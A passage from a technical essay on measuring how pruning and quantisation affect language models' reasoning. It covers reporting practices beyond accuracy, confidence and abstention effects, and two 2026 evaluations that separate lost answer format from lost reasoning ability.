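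A single edit might improve the ranking of two options, make the model overconfident and move probability to other words at the same time. In that case, it helps to first divide each option's probability by the total for the two options, then fit a temperature to the results. If the compressed model's loss is still higher than the original model's after the same treatment, its probabilities are probably less informative about which answers are right.

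Even the first row doesn't establish better reasoning. LASER's gains on CounterFact belong there, and much of them may come from suppressing generic words.

### What to report

A claim about reasoning is much easier to assess if the paper reports the following for both the original and the compressed model.

| Item | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Classification and generation accuracy, with the number of unreadable answers | A change that comes only from the format |
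| Full-vocabulary and option-normalised loss, each with a paired interval | A shift of probability into or out of the listed options |
| Loss after temperature fitting, with a separate temperature for each model | A change in general confidence |
| Corrected and spoiled answers, counted separately | Chance, and gains that hide losses |
| Results on a fresh test set | Selection among edits |
| Results with reworded prompts and different numbers of examples | Adaptation to a single prompt |

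The first four rows add little work for multiple-choice tests. Researchers can calculate them from the same questions if they save every option's probability and every written answer, and set aside some questions for fitting the temperatures. Option-normalised loss doesn't apply to benchmarks such as GSM8K, which have no listed options. The loss on the reasoning tokens and the share of answers that reach the token limit are more informative for these benchmarks.

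A fresh test set should come from a different source if the claim is about reasoning in general. New GSM8K questions would show that an edit's gain wasn't a product of the search, but the gain could still depend on the style of GSM8K questions. In the AWQ example, the damage showed up only on a second benchmark.

Answers to five rewordings of one question aren't five independent results. If a model always gets all five right or all five wrong, treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2. Miller measured this effect on 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when every answer counted as independent and 1.62 when the calculation grouped answers by problem. The study of disposition drift handles rewordings by resampling whole questions with all their versions.

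### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy alone is enough when the user sees only the model's first choice, every mistake is about equally serious, and the test matches the intended use. For example, the owner of a program that sorts messages into fixed folders needs to know how many go to the wrong folder, and a paired interval on accuracy is enough to measure this. However, Chen, Bruna and Bietti note that loss is the better measure when accuracy is close to 100%, because few mistakes remain to tell two models apart.

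Probabilities matter if the system abstains when it is unsure. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a person checks every answer with confidence below 0.80. The original model gives 700 answers above the threshold, of which 690 are right, while the compressed model gives 950, of which 780 are right. The number of unchecked mistakes rises from 10 to 170, although accuracy is the same.

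Probabilities also matter for ranking. A search engine that sorts documents by probability of relevance depends on the order of the whole list, but accuracy measures only the top result.

When a model samples its answers, its chance of being right depends on the exact probability it assigns to the correct answer. In one of Miller's examples, that probability is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test. The model is right 66.7% of the time if it samples its answers but 75% of the time if it always picks the more probable one. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise in a test. Compression that flattened these probabilities without changing which answer was more probable would lower the sampled score and leave the other at 75%.

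### What two evaluations from 2026 measure

Von Rad and colleagues tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. They measured preservation by dividing the compressed model's accuracy by the original's and averaging this ratio over the benchmarks in each group. They published a 95% interval for each benchmark accuracy but didn't compare the models question by question.

The paper's main finding is that compression preserves knowledge better than reasoning, but the ratio includes points earned by guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B with half its weights removed by Wanda, subtracting the score expected from guessing before dividing lowers the knowledge ratio from 84% to 72%. The reasoning ratio falls from 40% to about 17%, because the pruned model scores no better than chance on GPQA-Diamond, which now contributes nothing. Correcting for chance widens the gap in this case, but the knowledge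 and reasoning benchmarks still differ in answer format.

Wang and Bagci examined how much such differences matter in earlier studies. They could recompute 13 published rankings of which tasks compression or other damage harms most. In nine, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. One finding that survived was that removing a fifth of a model's layers lowered GSM8K accuracy from 50.0% to 10.6%, while MMLU accuracy held up even when the model had to write a chain of thought. This is better evidence that multi-step arithmetic is fragile than a comparison between written and multiple-choice answers would be.

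Their own experiments compared short-answer tasks in the same formats, with predictions registered in advance. Addition became more fragile with each extra number in all 20 combinations of model and damage that they could test. Tasks with a small margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one also tended to fail earlier. In six of seven models, this margin predicted failure better than the original model's accuracy did.

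Those results don't carry over reliably to longer answers, so a short-answer test can't replace a test of written reasoning. Wang and Bagci tested GSM8K, programming, instruction following and function calling in four models, under random noise and under pruning. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) kept roughly the same fragility rank, below the 75% they had predicted. GSM8K was more fragile under pruning in three of the four models.

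Von Rad and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Comparing it with GSM8K accuracy reveals some striking mismatches:

| Model and method | Perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPTQ | 13.15 → 12.96 | 71.0% → 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Wanda | 7.02 → 8.69 | 71.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, SparseGPT | 7.02 → 7.91 | 71.7% → 0.8% |

Wanda's gain is about 11 questions and could easily be noise. The collapse under SparseGPT is real, but it may come from how the 32-billion-parameter model presents or finishes its answers rather than from a loss of arithmetic ability. Two facts suggest this explanation. Perplexity rose less under SparseGPT than under Wanda, and the original 32-billion-parameter model already scored far below the 14-billion-parameter version's 89.3%. Counting unreadable and unfinished answers would test it.

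In another of their experiments, pruning only part of Llama 3.1 8B, such as its attention blocks or the first half of its layers, removed 9.6% of all weights. The model kept at least 93% of its knowledge score but only 10–21% of its reasoning score, compared with 40% after Wanda removed half of all weights. It also kept only 27–40% of its instruction-following score, compared with 73% after Wanda pruning. This raises the same question, because a model that no longer follows instructions may fail a reasoning test even if it can still solve the problems.

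Wang and Bagci separated these possibilities in function calling, where a model has to request an action in a set format. Format failures made up 68% of the errors caused by damage. In 77% of those failures, the model still named the right function with the right arguments.

Wang and Bagci also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require known answers. They fitted each of three signals to the drop in correct answers in seven models, then used it to predict the drop in an eighth. The rate of template failures explained 38% of the variation. The rise in NLL on a fixed text and the KL divergence from the original model both did worse than always predicting the average drop. The damaged models' confidence also fell more slowly than their accuracy, so it gave little warning. They conclude that detecting this kind of damage requires questions with known answers or human oversight.

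Neither evaluation reports the loss on the correct benchmark answers before and after compression, so we can't place their results in the table of joint outcomes. Von Rad and colleagues show how much the damage varies between tasks and methods, while Wang and Bagci do more to distinguish lost content from lost format.
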